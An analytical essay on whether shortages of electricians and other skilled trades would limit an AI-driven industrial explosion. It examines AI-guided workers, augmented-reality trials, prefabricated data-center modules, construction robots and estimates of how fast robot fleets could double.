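Bara's example has AI taking over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. Both dates are unreliable because the example sets the world's AI computing power at about 10^22 operations per year, while Bara's introduction gives that figure per second. The example therefore starts with about 31.5 million times too little computing power. With the correction, the world already has enough for all the cognitive work in the example. It would have enough for the physical work in about six years, or in about ten months if computing power doubled every six months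 instead of growing 22% a year as Bara assumes.

By contrast, the example's assumption of only 500,000 workers, fewer than the number of electricians in the United States, makes its dates too early. With the world's workforce of about 3.5 billion and the corrected starting point, AI would have enough computing power for physical work after about 50 years at 22% annual growth, or 7 years if computing power doubled every six months. None of these dates includes the time needed to build robots.

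In Bara's model, physical work also limits growth less than the word "bottleneck" suggests. His formula for output sets σ at 1, so enough cognitive work can make up for any shortage of physical work. If physical work accounts for half of output and the number of workers never changes, output still grows half as fast as computing power. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, growth would almost stop once cognitive work was plentiful, unless more people learned to do the physical work or it became more productive.

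## Could AI guidance let less skilled workers do skilled work?

Trades are slow to learn partly because workers have to know what to do next. If an AI system could watch a beginner through a camera and explain each step through an earpiece, more people might be able to do skilled work before robots can. Forethought calls this AI-directed human labor and expects it to be the first stage of an industrial explosion.

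Forethought proposes that workers carry phones with cameras and microphones so that AI can give each of them specific advice in real time. AI would also use the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and would coordinate large projects by tracking everyone and adjusting the plan. Forethought thinks firms could in principle adopt this quickly because it requires only smarter AI, though regulation and people's willingness to adapt would affect the pace.

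Forethought guesses that physical output would rise about tenfold. It multiplies factors of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run organizations and 2 for more people doing manual work, then rounds the result from 12 down to 10.

### Checking the factors

The factor for more productive workers assumes that AI brings everyone up to the level of the very best. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the average (better than about five in six colleagues) produced 1.2 times the average output. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the average (roughly one in 740) produces 1.6 times the average. A similar study gives 1.9. Forethought also points to the pay of American laborers, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour, but pay depends on location as well as output.

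David Manheim, a risk researcher, objected that assuming a bell curve determines the answer in advance. If ability has a fat tail, he argued, a few people are many times better than the rest, and bringing everyone up to their level would more than double output. Benjamin Todd, who has reviewed research on how much workers differ, replied that most studies find something close to a bell curve even when they measure output objectively, and that much wider gaps appear mainly in elite office jobs. He conceded that the studies may miss some effects, such as a worker's influence on team morale.

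Even if Manheim is right about how much workers differ in productivity, AI guidance could close only part of the gap. The best electrician on a site may be fast because of 20 years of hands-on practice, which instructions through an earpiece can't replace.

The factor of 3 comes from comparisons of whole firms. Firms two standard deviations above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. Forethought uses two standard deviations rather than more because AI without advanced robots can't quickly improve a firm's equipment. But productive firms also tend to hire better workers, so multiplying this factor by the first counts some of the gain twice. A construction site also differs from a firm because dozens of contractors share it for a year or two and then leave.

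The time crews lose is a more direct test of how much better planning could raise output. Crews at American nuclear sites worked productively for only a quarter of their hours, so planning that raised the share to three-quarters would have tripled their output. Where crews work productively 40% of the time, even perfect planning could raise output only 2.5-fold, so tripling output is plausible only at badly run sites.

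AI planning tools can shorten schedules, but they may not remove a project's physical, regulatory and labor limits, according to *Hyperscale Data Center Construction* (2026), an article in ThinkSet, a consultancy's magazine. They would be most useful for problems like the crowded rooms at Abilene. The article also warns of new disputes, such as whether a contractor can defend a schedule that software produced.

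The last factor assumes that many office workers switch to physical work. Manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so the manual workforce might not double even if most office workers switched. Doubling the number of electricians would take about five years at the fastest plausible rate of training. This factor is therefore close to 1 at first, unless AI guidance makes beginners useful much sooner.

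### What trials have found

Most evidence on AI assistance comes from desk work. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review of randomized trials, lists consultants, web developers and customer service agents as typical subjects. Gains can be large when the whole task is done on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with chatbots outperformed novices without them on seven of eight sets of biology problems, and outperformed experts on three of the four sets that experts also took.

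Results were much weaker when novices had to use their hands. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use leading chatbots and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. In the chatbot group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At growing cells, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any chatbot.

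Across all the tasks, chatbots made success on a typical one an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. AI models have improved much since mid-2025, and these participants had to type questions or upload photos, so a newer system that watches continuously could do better.

Augmented reality (AR) comes closer to Forethought's idea, because a headset lays instructions over the wearer's view of the work. *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (2026) reviews controlled studies of assembly and maintenance in which AR reduced time and errors compared with paper or screen instructions. AR training improved performance by about 0.6 standard deviations on average, enough to move an average trainee past about 73% of those who trained conventionally. Forethought's estimate for better workers assumes a shift of three standard deviations. The two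 scales measure different things, but a shift of 0.6 on Forethought's scale would raise output by about 12%.

*Enhancing performance in bolt torque tightening using a connected torque wrench* (2025) compares paper instructions with AR linked to an electronic wrench. With paper instructions, 67.6% of participants made errors, such as choosing the wrong bolt or breaking the sequence. With AR, participants made far fewer errors, and they finished sooner largely because they spent less time reading instructions and writing down results.

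AR can also teach beginners a hand skill. In *WeldAR*, Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues (2026) put a headset inside a welding helmet to show beginners whether they were holding and moving the torch correctly. The 24 participants each practiced for about 25 minutes with the headset and 25 minutes with instructional videos, and half started with each. The researchers scored how people moved the torch, not how strong the welds were. On the first test without guidance, those who had started with the headset scored better than those who had started with videos. They improved most in torch speed and one of the torch's angles. They were no better at keeping the tip the right distance from the metal, perhaps because the headset's own distance readings were off by an average of 2.6 mm in a target range only 9 mm wide.

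This kind of help could ease the shortage of instructors. A welding instructor can rarely see into a booth during a weld and usually judges the result afterward. Electrical apprentices may benefit similarly from tools in a Google-funded training program. AIwire (2025) lists software that plans panel layouts, cameras that spot wiring mistakes before drywall covers them, and programs that use heat readings to find breakers at risk of overheating.

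### From pilots to building sites

Remote expert guidance is more than a decade old. Fortune (2014) described a company that gave its younger field workers safety glasses with a camera, microphone and speaker, so that veterans in a central office, some no longer suited to climbing onto roofs, could watch and instruct them. Many later augmented reality projects never got past the pilot stage. Alagusundaram (2026, *Why Industrial Augmented Reality Pilots Failed To Scale*) argues that wider use depends less on headsets than on software that recognizes equipment, reads its live data and works across many machines.

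In June 2026, the research institute of China Southern Power Grid, a state utility, finished validating prototype AI glasses for installing and removing electricity meters, according to a Chinese newspaper report by 钱, 王 and colleagues (2026), *南网科研院率先完成工业级AI作业眼镜研发*. The institute designed them for field conditions, because ordinary AI glasses had blurred at close range and worked poorly in dim light. The glasses read the meter without a network connection, diagnose faults, give spoken warnings and record the job for supervisors. They also serve as protective eyewear. The report includes no figures for time saved or errors avoided, and changing a meter is far simpler than wiring a data center.

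Building sites would be a harder setting for the technology. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) recommends that trials cover conditions including noise, gloves, dust, protective equipment, unreliable connections and outdated or conflicting procedures. The instructions also have to be correct. Campfire's Spark software turns manuals and 3D design files into step-by-step guidance, but experts are still responsible for checking it, according to Williams's *Turning Company Manuals into AI Work Instructions* (2026).

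### One job, step by step

Terminating a medium-voltage cable is an example of work where guidance would help. These cables carry power at thousands of volts from a campus substation to the transformers beside each building. Each cable has a metal core inside thick insulation, surrounded by a thin conductive layer and a metal shield that keep the electric field even. To connect the cable, an electrician has to cut back the outer layers, which concentrates the field where they end, and fit a sleeve called a termination that spreads the field out again.

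| Step | What AI could supply | What still depends on the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the cable, test that it is dead and ground it | The right order, and a check of photos and meter readings | Using the tester properly and keeping clear of live parts nearby |
| Cut back the outer layers | Exact lengths, and a camera check of each | Cutting through the conductive layer without nicking the insulation |
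| Clean the insulation | A reminder to wipe toward the conductive layer, never away from it | Leaving no dirt or moisture behind |
| Fit the sleeve and crimp on the connector | The right kit, connector and crimping tool | Placing the sleeve without trapping air |
| Bolt up, test and energize | A record of the bolt tension, and help interpreting the test | Deciding that it is safe to turn on the power |

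A small nick or air pocket can cause tiny discharges that erode the insulation until the cable fails months later. A camera might detect a visible nick before the sleeve covers it, but it can't detect by touch how deep the blade is going.

Suppose reading, measuring, checking and recording take a third of the time on such a job. If AI removed all of that work, the crew would finish 1.5 times as fast, and any further speedup would have to come from faster handwork. Guidance should help more with fault-finding, where an electrician may spend hours working out why a machine won't start and minutes fixing it.

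*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) offers a general reason for this difference. Automating the expert part of a job can open it to more people, while automating the easy part can make it harder to enter. AI could take over much of the expertise in fault-finding, but a good deal of the expertise in cable termination is manual skill.

### Who may legally do the work

A beginner guided by AI is still legally a beginner. Texas, for example, requires apprentices to work under the on-site supervision of a licensed electrician, so a journeyman watching by video would not be enough. Federal safety rules let only a "qualified person", someone trained in the equipment and its hazards, work on live parts. A trainee can count as qualified for tasks they have shown they can do safely, but only under a qualified person's direct supervision. The licensed contractor is still responsible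 for a guided helper's mistakes.

The limits on apprentice numbers leave more room to add labor. If each apprentice adds 0.4 of a journeyman's work without AI, raising the national average to the common maximum of one apprentice per journeyman would increase the trade's labor by about 30%. If AI guidance raised each apprentice's contribution to 0.6, the total gain would be about 48%.

### Moving the work into factories

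Builders can also save skilled hours on site by moving work to factories. A factory can install switchgear, batteries and wiring in a steel-framed power room, or pumps and heat exchangers on a cooling skid, while crews are still pouring the foundations. The site crew then sets each unit in place, connects it and tests it.

In *The Wild Wild West of Lego Datacenters*, the research firm SemiAnalysis describes trade labor as a bottleneck that money can't quickly solve. It reports that Crusoe raised pay by 30% to attract workers to Abilene, and that electricians account for 30% to 40% of construction hours. According to a summary of the firm's calculations in Longport's *SemiAnalysis*, moving mechanical and electrical installation into factories would cut site labor by about 63%, to 4,500 hours per megawatt, and the need for licensed electricians by about 85%.

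Those figures imply about 12,000 hours per megawatt for the conventional method, or 6 person-years. That is more than CSIS estimates for an entire data center and closer to the figure implied by the hours at Abilene. Factory work probably reduces the need for licensed electricians by more than it reduces total hours, because a worker can learn one kind of connection and repeat it hundreds of times while a few experienced people check the results. Wartime shipyards taught flat welding in much the same way.

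Amazon has similar hopes for a prefabricated design called Project Houdini. Fitting out a data hall usually takes 60,000 to 80,000 labor hours and about 15 weeks before servers can go in, according to Channel IAM. Amazon wants to truck in modules the size of a semi-trailer, with racks, power distribution, cabling and lighting already installed, and begin installing servers within two to three weeks. Shopifreaks' *Amazon's internal Project Houdini aims to cut data center construction* (2026) attributes the figures to internal documents obtained by Business Insider, which include an estimate that the design could save up to 50,000 electrician hours on site per data center, or about 25 person-years.

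These savings are targets and model results. The measured examples are narrower, such as the weeks saved by factory-made walls at Abilene. Flex, which sells modular equipment, claims its approach speeds up construction by 30% (Martucci 2026, *Modular approach can speed data center construction by 30%*). Chinese state media make a similar case for a prefabricated power hub (Wang 2026, *China launches prefabricated power hub to speed data centers, cut costs*).

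Prefabrication works best when designs repeat, but each new generation of chips makes it harder to reuse them. Modules can also create work, such as the extra quality checks at the most recent American nuclear projects. Factories need workers too, but they can use people without a trade. Binder expects more people to crowd into factories in the first years of an industrial boom.

### How far the workforce could stretch

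The table below estimates how many gigawatts of data centers the United States could build each year if a quarter of its electricians worked on them. It starts from 2.4 electrician-years per megawatt. The last column adds 0.6 electrician-years per megawatt for building a matching power plant, and assumes that prefabrication saves no labor on the plant. The gain from guidance and planning applies to all the work, including the power plant.

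| Case | Electricians' data center hours moved off site | Gain from guidance and planning | Data centers only | With matching power plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods | None | None | 85 GW a year | 70 GW a year |
| Cautious | 20% | 1.1 times | 120 GW | 90 GW |
| Middle | 50% | 1.25 times | 210 GW | 140 GW |
| Optimistic | 85% | 1.5 times | 860 GW | 320 GW |

The percentages are illustrative except for the 85%, which is SemiAnalysis's estimate, applied here to all of an electrician's work on a data center. SemiAnalysis's figures imply 1.8 to 2.4 electrician-years per megawatt (30% to 40% of 12,000 hours). Using that range would leave the results for data centers alone unchanged or raise them by up to a third. Using 30% to 40% of the 12.1 person-years per megawatt at Abilene would instead lower those results by a third to a half.

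In the optimistic case, the same electricians could build ten times as many data centers, which happens to match Forethought's overall estimate. Nearly all of that gain comes from factories, and little comes from better advice. Once the electricians also have to build power plants, the gain falls below fivefold.

For the next few years, something between the cautious and middle cases seems more likely. SemiAnalysis expects modular construction to account for more than 30% of all operating capacity by the end of 2028, according to a Chinese summary by 许, *SemiAnalysis：AWS、Meta推行“模块化”数据中心，建设周期压缩36%、降本8%*. If 30% of new capacity were modular and each modular project saved 85% of its electrician hours, the average saving would be about 26%. The modular share should be higher among new buildings than among all buildings, since few older ones are modular.

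The electricians who remained on site would do the work that is hardest to teach, such as terminations, fault-finding and testing live equipment. The gains would also come only once, because people's efficiency can rise only so far. In the middle case, the limit that includes power plants doubles, which would postpone the shortage by three years if construction were doubling every three years.

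## Can robots do the work, and how fast could they multiply?

In 2026, robots on American building sites dig, drill, mark floors and lift solar panels, but people still do nearly all the electrical work. Robots that could wire a building would loosen the labor limit permanently, because a factory can make a robot in far less time than the four or five years it takes to train an electrician. Most estimates put the doubling time of the robot population at one to two years once machines can do every job. The harder period comes before that, when people would have to build the factories, chip plants and power lines for the first large fleets.

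### Robots on building sites

Contractors' use of robots more than doubled in 2026, according to a study by the research firm BuiltWorlds reported in Contractor (2026). Small machines that repeat one task have done best so far, but *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) describes how that is beginning to change. In August the investment group SoftBank backed Gravis Robotics, which automates excavators, in a $200 million deal.

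| Job | What the robot does | Who works with it | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout marking | Prints the floor plan on the concrete, using a laser tracker to find its position | One operator, instead of two people with tape and chalk | Clear the floor and resolve clashes between the plan and the building |
| Ceiling drilling | Drills anchor holes where the digital building model places them | One operator | Move the robot between rooms, then hang the pipe and cable trays |
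| Excavation | Digs without anyone in the cab | Someone to set the task and watch the machine | Find buried cables, dig by hand near them and shore up trenches |
| Solar installation | Lifts heavy panels onto their racks | A small crew | Supply the panels, finish the fastening and connect the wiring |
| Work on live power lines | Strips a live wire and clamps a branch line to it from an insulated truck | A few lineworkers on the ground | Position the truck and handle damaged or unusual poles |
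| Turbine inspection and repair | Crawls through the narrow gap inside a generator, or sands and recoats a wind turbine blade | A small team of technicians | Open the machine, judge the faults and replace parts |

Manufacturers usually claim that their machines work two to five times as fast as a manual crew, but there are few independent measurements. The claims also tend to cover only the step the robot performs. A machine that doubles the speed of lifting solar panels doesn't double the speed of building a solar farm, because crews still have to drive the posts and connect the cables.

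Construction robots have advanced furthest in excavation. By August 2026, Bedrock Robotics had excavators digging with empty cabs on projects for the contractors Sundt and Zachry (Obando 2026, *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*). Bedrock fits its equipment to existing excavators, so it can grow without a new excavator factory. Solar is another early market, because a solar farm repeats the same few steps thousands of times on open ground. MasTec, a large contractor, plans to use systems from the startup Gritt across its solar sites (Thibault 2026, *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects*).

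These machines would do little to speed up data center construction. Digging comes at the start, and the first building at Abilene took nine months to become operational after its shell was complete. Robots that do layout and drilling would help more, because electricians and pipefitters do a lot of both. If the two tasks took 10% of electricians' hours and robots took them over completely, the same electricians could finish about 11% more work. The turbine robots don't install turbines, but they save technicians time on maintenance, which frees more of them to install new ones.

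### Operating machines from a distance

Teleoperation, in which a person or an AI system controls a machine remotely, is one way around robots' lack of skill. Binder notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remote machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. In the 1990s, Japanese contractors used remote-controlled excavators and dump trucks to clear debris below Mount Unzen, an active volcano. Binder argues that although the machines could do skilled work, remote control was worth its cost only in places like these, which were too dangerous or too hard for a person to reach.

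A shortage of workers could make operating robots remotely worthwhile in more places. Operators in the Philippines already help run robots that stock shelves in Japanese convenience stores. In principle, an electrician in Manila could work remotely on a site in Texas without a visa, and three shifts of operators in different time zones could keep one robot running 24 hours a day.

Operating a machine from far away involves a delay that no equipment can remove. Manila is about 13,000 km from Texas, and light in optical fiber covers about 200,000 km a second, so a signal takes at least 130 milliseconds to get there and back, and longer on real networks. An excavator operator can cope with that, especially if software handles the fine movements, but the delay seriously hampers someone trying to feel whether a connector has seated. If a remote electrician took three times as long as one on site,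 a project would need three to replace one. That could still be cheap where pay is low, but it would use up the world's supply of electricians faster.

Remote operators can't meet rules that require a licensed electrician on site. Someone also has to be there to charge and move the machine, and to free it when it gets stuck. Teleoperation therefore mostly shifts work from one place to another unless one operator can run several machines, which is realistic for excavators that spend much of their time waiting for trucks.

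Its larger contribution may be as training data. Developers record people operating robots and use the recordings to teach AI systems the same movements. Humanoid Guide's *Field notes · Day one* (2026), from an industry summit in Stuttgart, reports that the carmaker Renault and the robot maker Wandercraft need about six months to teach a robot one industrial skill this way, with simulation as a further step. At that pace, one team would need 25 years to teach a trade made up of 50 such skills, but 25 teams could do it in one year. Developers can copy a finished skill to every robot of the same kind, whereas each human apprentice has to be trained separately.

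### From folding laundry to wiring a substation

Progress in AI is giving robots more general abilities. Binder reports that language models now control robot arms and fly drones. Robots trained on recordings of people operating them can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

Folding laundry is a real test for robots because cloth takes a different shape each time. But a badly folded shirt does no harm, and the robot can try again.

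Wiring a substation is a long sequence of different steps, and a mistake in one can ruin the rest. If a robot succeeded at each step 95% of the time and couldn't correct its own mistakes, it would get through 20 steps without an error 36% of the time and 100 steps less than 1% of the time. To have a 90% chance of finishing 100 steps, it would need to succeed at each one 99.9% of the time. Robots that detect and fix their errors can have a lower success rate per step, but some electrical errors are hard to detect. Control wires run from the breakers and transformers to relays, the devices that detect a fault and signal a breaker to open. A wire on the wrong terminal may look neat but leave the relay unable to open the breaker. Other parts of the job need strength and touch, such as pulling stiff cable through a duct and terminating it.

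Factory trials show that robots are far from ready for even simple production work. In a test of picking and placing rubber parts, the household-appliance maker Arcelik-LG achieved 85% success with one attempt every 12 seconds, or about one failure every 80 seconds, according to Humanoid Guide. Renault and Arcelik-LG found that motors overheat after two to three hours. A Siemens speaker said that prototypes run for two to four hours, compared with factory shifts of 8 to 12 hours.

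On a building site, machines must also deal with mud, rain, ladders and other crews. An industry source told Athow and Hale (2026) that construction sites are probably one of the hardest environments for robots. Builders could make the job easier by changing what they build. Binder argues that people designed today's production around human hands, and that machines could use tools bolted straight to a robot arm. In a data center, power connections might snap together, replacing cable that someone has to strip and crimp. Moving work into factories, where robots already do best, would also make the job easier.

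### How fast robots could build robots

The world's robots are multiplying slowly. Forethought calculates that the most recent doubling took six years. The number of industrial robots in operation rose 9% in 2025, to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR 2026), and at that rate the number would double in eight years. Demand can speed this up. Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025) reports that China's stock passed one million in 2021 and reached 2,027,000 in 2024, so it doubled in three to four years. Nearly all of these robots are arms fixed to factory floors, and people built and installed them.

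Forethought estimates that the first doubling by robots that build other robots might take about a year. It assumes that AI controls machines as well as people control their own bodies, and that machines are no better than today's. One of its two calculations asks how quickly physical capital (buildings, machines and infrastructure) produces its own value in new goods:

doubling time ≈ value of the capital / value it adds each year

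Forethought reports that American manufacturing added $2.6 billion of value in 2022 with $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both figures must be in trillions. The data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis that Binder uses in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* put private plant and equipment in the whole economy at about $27 trillion, so $5.4 trillion would be a fifth of the total, while $5.4 billion is less than the price of two buildings at Abilene. The slip doesn't change the result, because the ratio is the same:

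5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Forethought then divides by two to four, because AI could run factories better than people do, which gives about six months to a year. It expects that working day and night would make up for the cost of labor, which the ratio leaves out. (Its summary table has the division upside down, although the worked example is right.)

The second calculation estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its price. An American laborer earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes a robot would work three times as many hours and twice as productively, so it would earn $240,000 a year and repay a $100,000 price in about five months. But a robot's price today includes only a small part of the factory's cost, which is spread over perhaps ten years. To double the number of robots in one year, investors would have to build new factories and pay for them ten times as fast.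 Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to one or two years, then shortens it to about a year because AI would replace much of the human thinking that goes into making a robot.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a simpler model, in which automated factories can copy themselves in two years and owners use three-quarters of them for that purpose. The number of factories would then grow 1.75-fold every two years and double in about two and a half. Binder estimates that a robot would pay for itself in six weeks, assuming it costs $30,000 and works nonstop at $30 an hour. Such a short payback would make investors eager to buy robots, but it doesn't show how quickly anyone could deliver them.

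### Binder's input-output estimate

Forethought's ratio is based on value added in manufacturing, so it leaves out the capital needed by the industries that supply factories with steel, power and transport. Binder includes that capital by using input-output tables, which are government statistics on what each industry buys from the others.

The idea is easiest to see with one industry that makes everything, including its own machines. Suppose that each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents to replace worn-out equipment, and needs 70 cents of buildings and machines to produce it. If the owners reinvest the remaining 40 cents, then

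growth rate = (1 − 0.50 − 0.10) / 0.70 ≈ 57% a year

With continuous compounding, such an industry doubles in about 1.2 years. Binder solves the same problem for about 400 industries at once, using American data for 2017. The solution is the mix of industries in which everything grows together at the fastest possible rate, which economists call the Von Neumann growth rate. An economy with this mix would make far more machinery and metal than today's and far fewer consumer goods.

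With free labor and plants running as they do now, *Part 1* gives a growth rate of 0.61 a year, so output doubles in about 14 months. Paying for robots and computers lowers the rate only to 0.56. Even if both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, output would double in just over two years. Running plants close to the capacity they could reach in a national emergency raises the rate to 0.79, but poorer mines and construction delays lower it to 0.59. If people also consumed about half of the net output, the rate would fall to 0.32, and output would double in about 2.2 years. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

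The tables record current production methods, so the estimate doesn't depend on any invention except the AI and robots. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder drops offices and other overhead that exist only for human workers, uses cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and borrows older methods that needed more labor and less capital. With these changes, his central estimate of the doubling time is four to eight months.

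At that speed, construction time matters much more. *Part 3* shows why with a single industry whose new capital starts to work only after a delay:

growth = a × e^(−growth × delay)

Here *a* is the growth rate without a delay. The table gives doubling times for two values of *a*. Capital is twice as productive in the second case as in the first.

| Delay between spending and first output | a = 0.8 a year | a = 1.6 a year |
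|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 14 months | 8.5 months |
| 1 year | 17 months | 11 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 15 months |

Doubling the productivity of capital halves the doubling time if there is no delay in building that capital, but cuts it by less than a third if the delay is two years. Anything that lengthens construction, including a shortage of electricians, would therefore cancel much of the gain from better machines. *Part 1* assumes average delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment. In *Part 3*, Binder also leaves out the long waits for transformers and turbines, because they come from order backlogs rather than manufacturing time. That is reasonable for an economy that has already restructured, but at the start the backlogs are a large part of the problem.

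### Who builds the first robot factories?

Today's economy has very few capable robots and lacks the industries that would make it grow fastest. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates how quickly the economy could change if machines could do every job from the first day and people kept consuming as much as they do now. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts from a low level. Electricity output grows slowest because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital. It doubles in 4.3 years if plants run as they do today, and again about 1.9 years later. Running plants around the clock would cut the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays and saving rates bring it back to between four and five years.

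Initial investment has a fairly small effect on how quickly robot-run industry grows, because the industry's own production soon contributes more to its growth than outside investment does. In a simple version of the model, robot-run industry doubles total output in about five years if it receives 13% of the economy's output each year, and in about 12 years if it receives 0.1%.

But in Binder's model, spending money is still enough to get the first factories and power plants built. The US has around 1,300 GW of generating capacity, so doubling it in about four years would mean adding about 325 GW a year, more than six times what the country added in 2024. At CSIS's figure of 6 person-years per megawatt, this would take about 1.95 million site workers, nearly a quarter of the American construction workforce. Robots could take over some of the work as their numbers grew, but the model has almost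 none at the start and about 20 million after four years, so people would have to do most of the early building.

Robot factories would need few construction workers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's largest factories. That output is about 600 times the 2025 total of 16,000. At 2,000 construction workers per factory, building them would take 40,000 people, or about 0.5% of the American construction workforce. Running the factories would take another 40,000 to 120,000 people, most of whom wouldn't need advanced skills.

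The time it takes to build factories limits robot production as much as the number of workers does. A new factory takes six to nine months in China when builders hurry and usually more than two years in the West, though converting a car plant can take as little as six months. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, is another limit. Existing suppliers could support only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if they sold to nobody else. Assuming demand jumps at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider production of 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 million to 10 million plausible.

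Building chip plants and power lines would increase demand for skilled tradespeople. A chip plant takes about two years to build and needs many of the electricians and pipefitters who would otherwise work on data centers. Readers of *Part 1* argued that chips would be the main obstacle to doubling the economy's capital each year. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of total capital to be the main obstacle, and that early investment could make up for long construction times. This is plausible for a mature economy, but a sudden boom leaves no time for early investment.

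The number of chips needed depends on how much computing it takes to control a robot, which is very uncertain. *Part 1* assumes about 10^15 operations a second for each worker, and a server that performs 30 times as many and draws 12 kilowatts. Ten million robots working around the clock would then need about 333,000 servers, which would draw about 4 GW. The robots' bodies would draw another 10 GW at 1 kilowatt each. But the 10^15 figure comes from an estimate for the human brain, and the highest plausible value of that estimate is about 10,000 times the lowest. If a robot needed 100 times as much computing, the servers would draw about 400 GW, nearly a third of the country's generating capacity, and electricians would have to wire all of those servers. Today's robots run on much smaller computers, so the low end seems more likely, at least for simple work.

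Investors in all these projects would compete for the same workers. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because buyers would bid for machinery and labor before the new factories could add to supply. Robot makers and data center owners could both afford to pay electricians very well. If robots were likely to earn back their price within months, it would make sense to send scarce electricians to robot factories and power plants first and leave some data centers unfinished.

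### When would robots match the electricians?

To illustrate how long the wait could be, suppose that 10,000 robots able to do everything an electrician does start work in the US in year 0, that each does as much as one electrician, and that their number doubles every year. Suppose also that the number of human electricians doubles every five years, the fastest plausible rate.

| Year | Human electricians | Robots doing electrical work | Robots' share of the work |
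|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 821,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 1,083,000 | 40,000 | 4% |
| 4 | 1,429,000 | 160,000 | 10% |
| 6 | 1,886,000 | 640,000 | 25% |
| 8 | 2,489,000 | 2,560,000 | 51% |

For the first five years, training people adds more labor than building robots does. The robots match today's 821,000 electricians after about 6.4 years. The human workforce is also growing, so the robots don't match it until about year eight. Two years after that, they would outnumber human electricians three to one.

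The next table shows how many years robots would take to match today's workforce. That time depends on three assumptions, and the doubling time is the most important.

| Robots at the start | Doubling every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8 years | 9.7 years | 19.4 years |
| 10,000 | 3.2 years | 6.4 years | 12.7 years |
| 100,000 | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 6.1 years |

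The date also depends on how much work each robot does. *Part 1* assumes that a robot working day and night replaces about four people. With a one-year doubling time, that would make the date two years earlier. If a robot had to cool down for most of the day and did a quarter of an electrician's work, the date would be two years later.

Factories run by people could also supply the early robots faster than the table's middle column suggests. Growing from 16,000 humanoids in 2025 to between 5 million and 10 million a year in 2030 would mean doubling production about every seven months. At that 2030 rate, a fleet the size of the electrical trade would be 8% to 16% of one year's production. If Denain and Rivière are right, factories could make enough robots within about three years of the jump in demand, and the timing would depend mainly on when a robot could do the job. Their estimate assumes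 that human engineers and workers run everything, so robots that helped build others would shorten those three years.

These figures leave out both the time it takes to invent such a robot and the contribution of robots that can do only part of the job. Robots that could pull cable and mount trays but not connect anything would free electricians for the rest of the work. That would help well before year 0, though the gain would stop growing once the remaining work filled the electricians' time.

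### The optimists and the skeptics

Binder is optimistic about robots because industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over 50 years and, he argues, have lacked only the ability to see and think. An AI that could do every remote job would have to master real-time control and spatial reasoning, so he thinks it could also run machines. If he is right, capable robots would follow soon after capable AI, and the startup period would be a few years of hectic building. People whose jobs had been automated would do the remaining tasks, though the skilled trades would be slow to absorb these workers.

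Forethought also expects growth to speed up. It estimates that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot fleet, because robots would become easier to make. With three doublings, a middle value, the fleet in the first table would match today's electricians after about 4.6 years instead of 6.4. The same calculation fits an unlimited number of doublings into six years, so physical limits would have to slow growth at some point. Forethought puts the fastest possible doubling time at days or weeks, by comparison with fruit flies and rats. We can't infer much from that limit about the first five years, when people would still be building the factories. Forethought expects AI-guided workers to do much of that early work and thinks they could raise output tenfold.

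Skeptics point to how slowly physical machines have spread. In mid-2026 Tesla was still installing its first production lines for Optimus, its humanoid robot, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Elon Musk had predicted that thousands would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025. He now calls Optimus Tesla's hardest product ever to scale up, because every part is new and no supply chain exists. China's Unitree makes more humanoids than any other company, but Denain and Rivière note that most buyers want them for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work. For the same reason, they don't trust the recent trend of production doubling every six months.

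The skeptics' other argument is that the connections and tests robots couldn't do would become what Jones and Tonetti call weak links, holding up buildings that robots had otherwise finished. If robots did 90% of the electrical hours on a site, it would still need a tenth of its electricians, and those would have to be the most experienced. The same number of electricians could therefore complete at most ten times as much work.

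The two sides mostly disagree about when robots will be able to do skilled work, not about what would happen afterward. Binder accepts that slow growth is possible if machines can't automate everything, and few skeptics argue that a robot able to do an electrician's job would stay rare for long. The skeptics have been more accurate about dates so far, but in 2026 excavators dug on American sites with nobody in the cab. Neither side has evidence that shows when a robot will be able to terminate a high-voltage cable.

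Even on the optimists' assumptions, there is a gap of several years. Binder's model starts with full automation, and electricity output still takes about four years to double. He acknowledges that early construction may be slower while builders learn to use automated methods. He also expects the economy to begin shifting toward automation before full automation arrives, which would shorten the wait. That preparation is visible in 2026 in factory-made power rooms and at sites where robots dig, but people with ordinary trade skills still do most of it.
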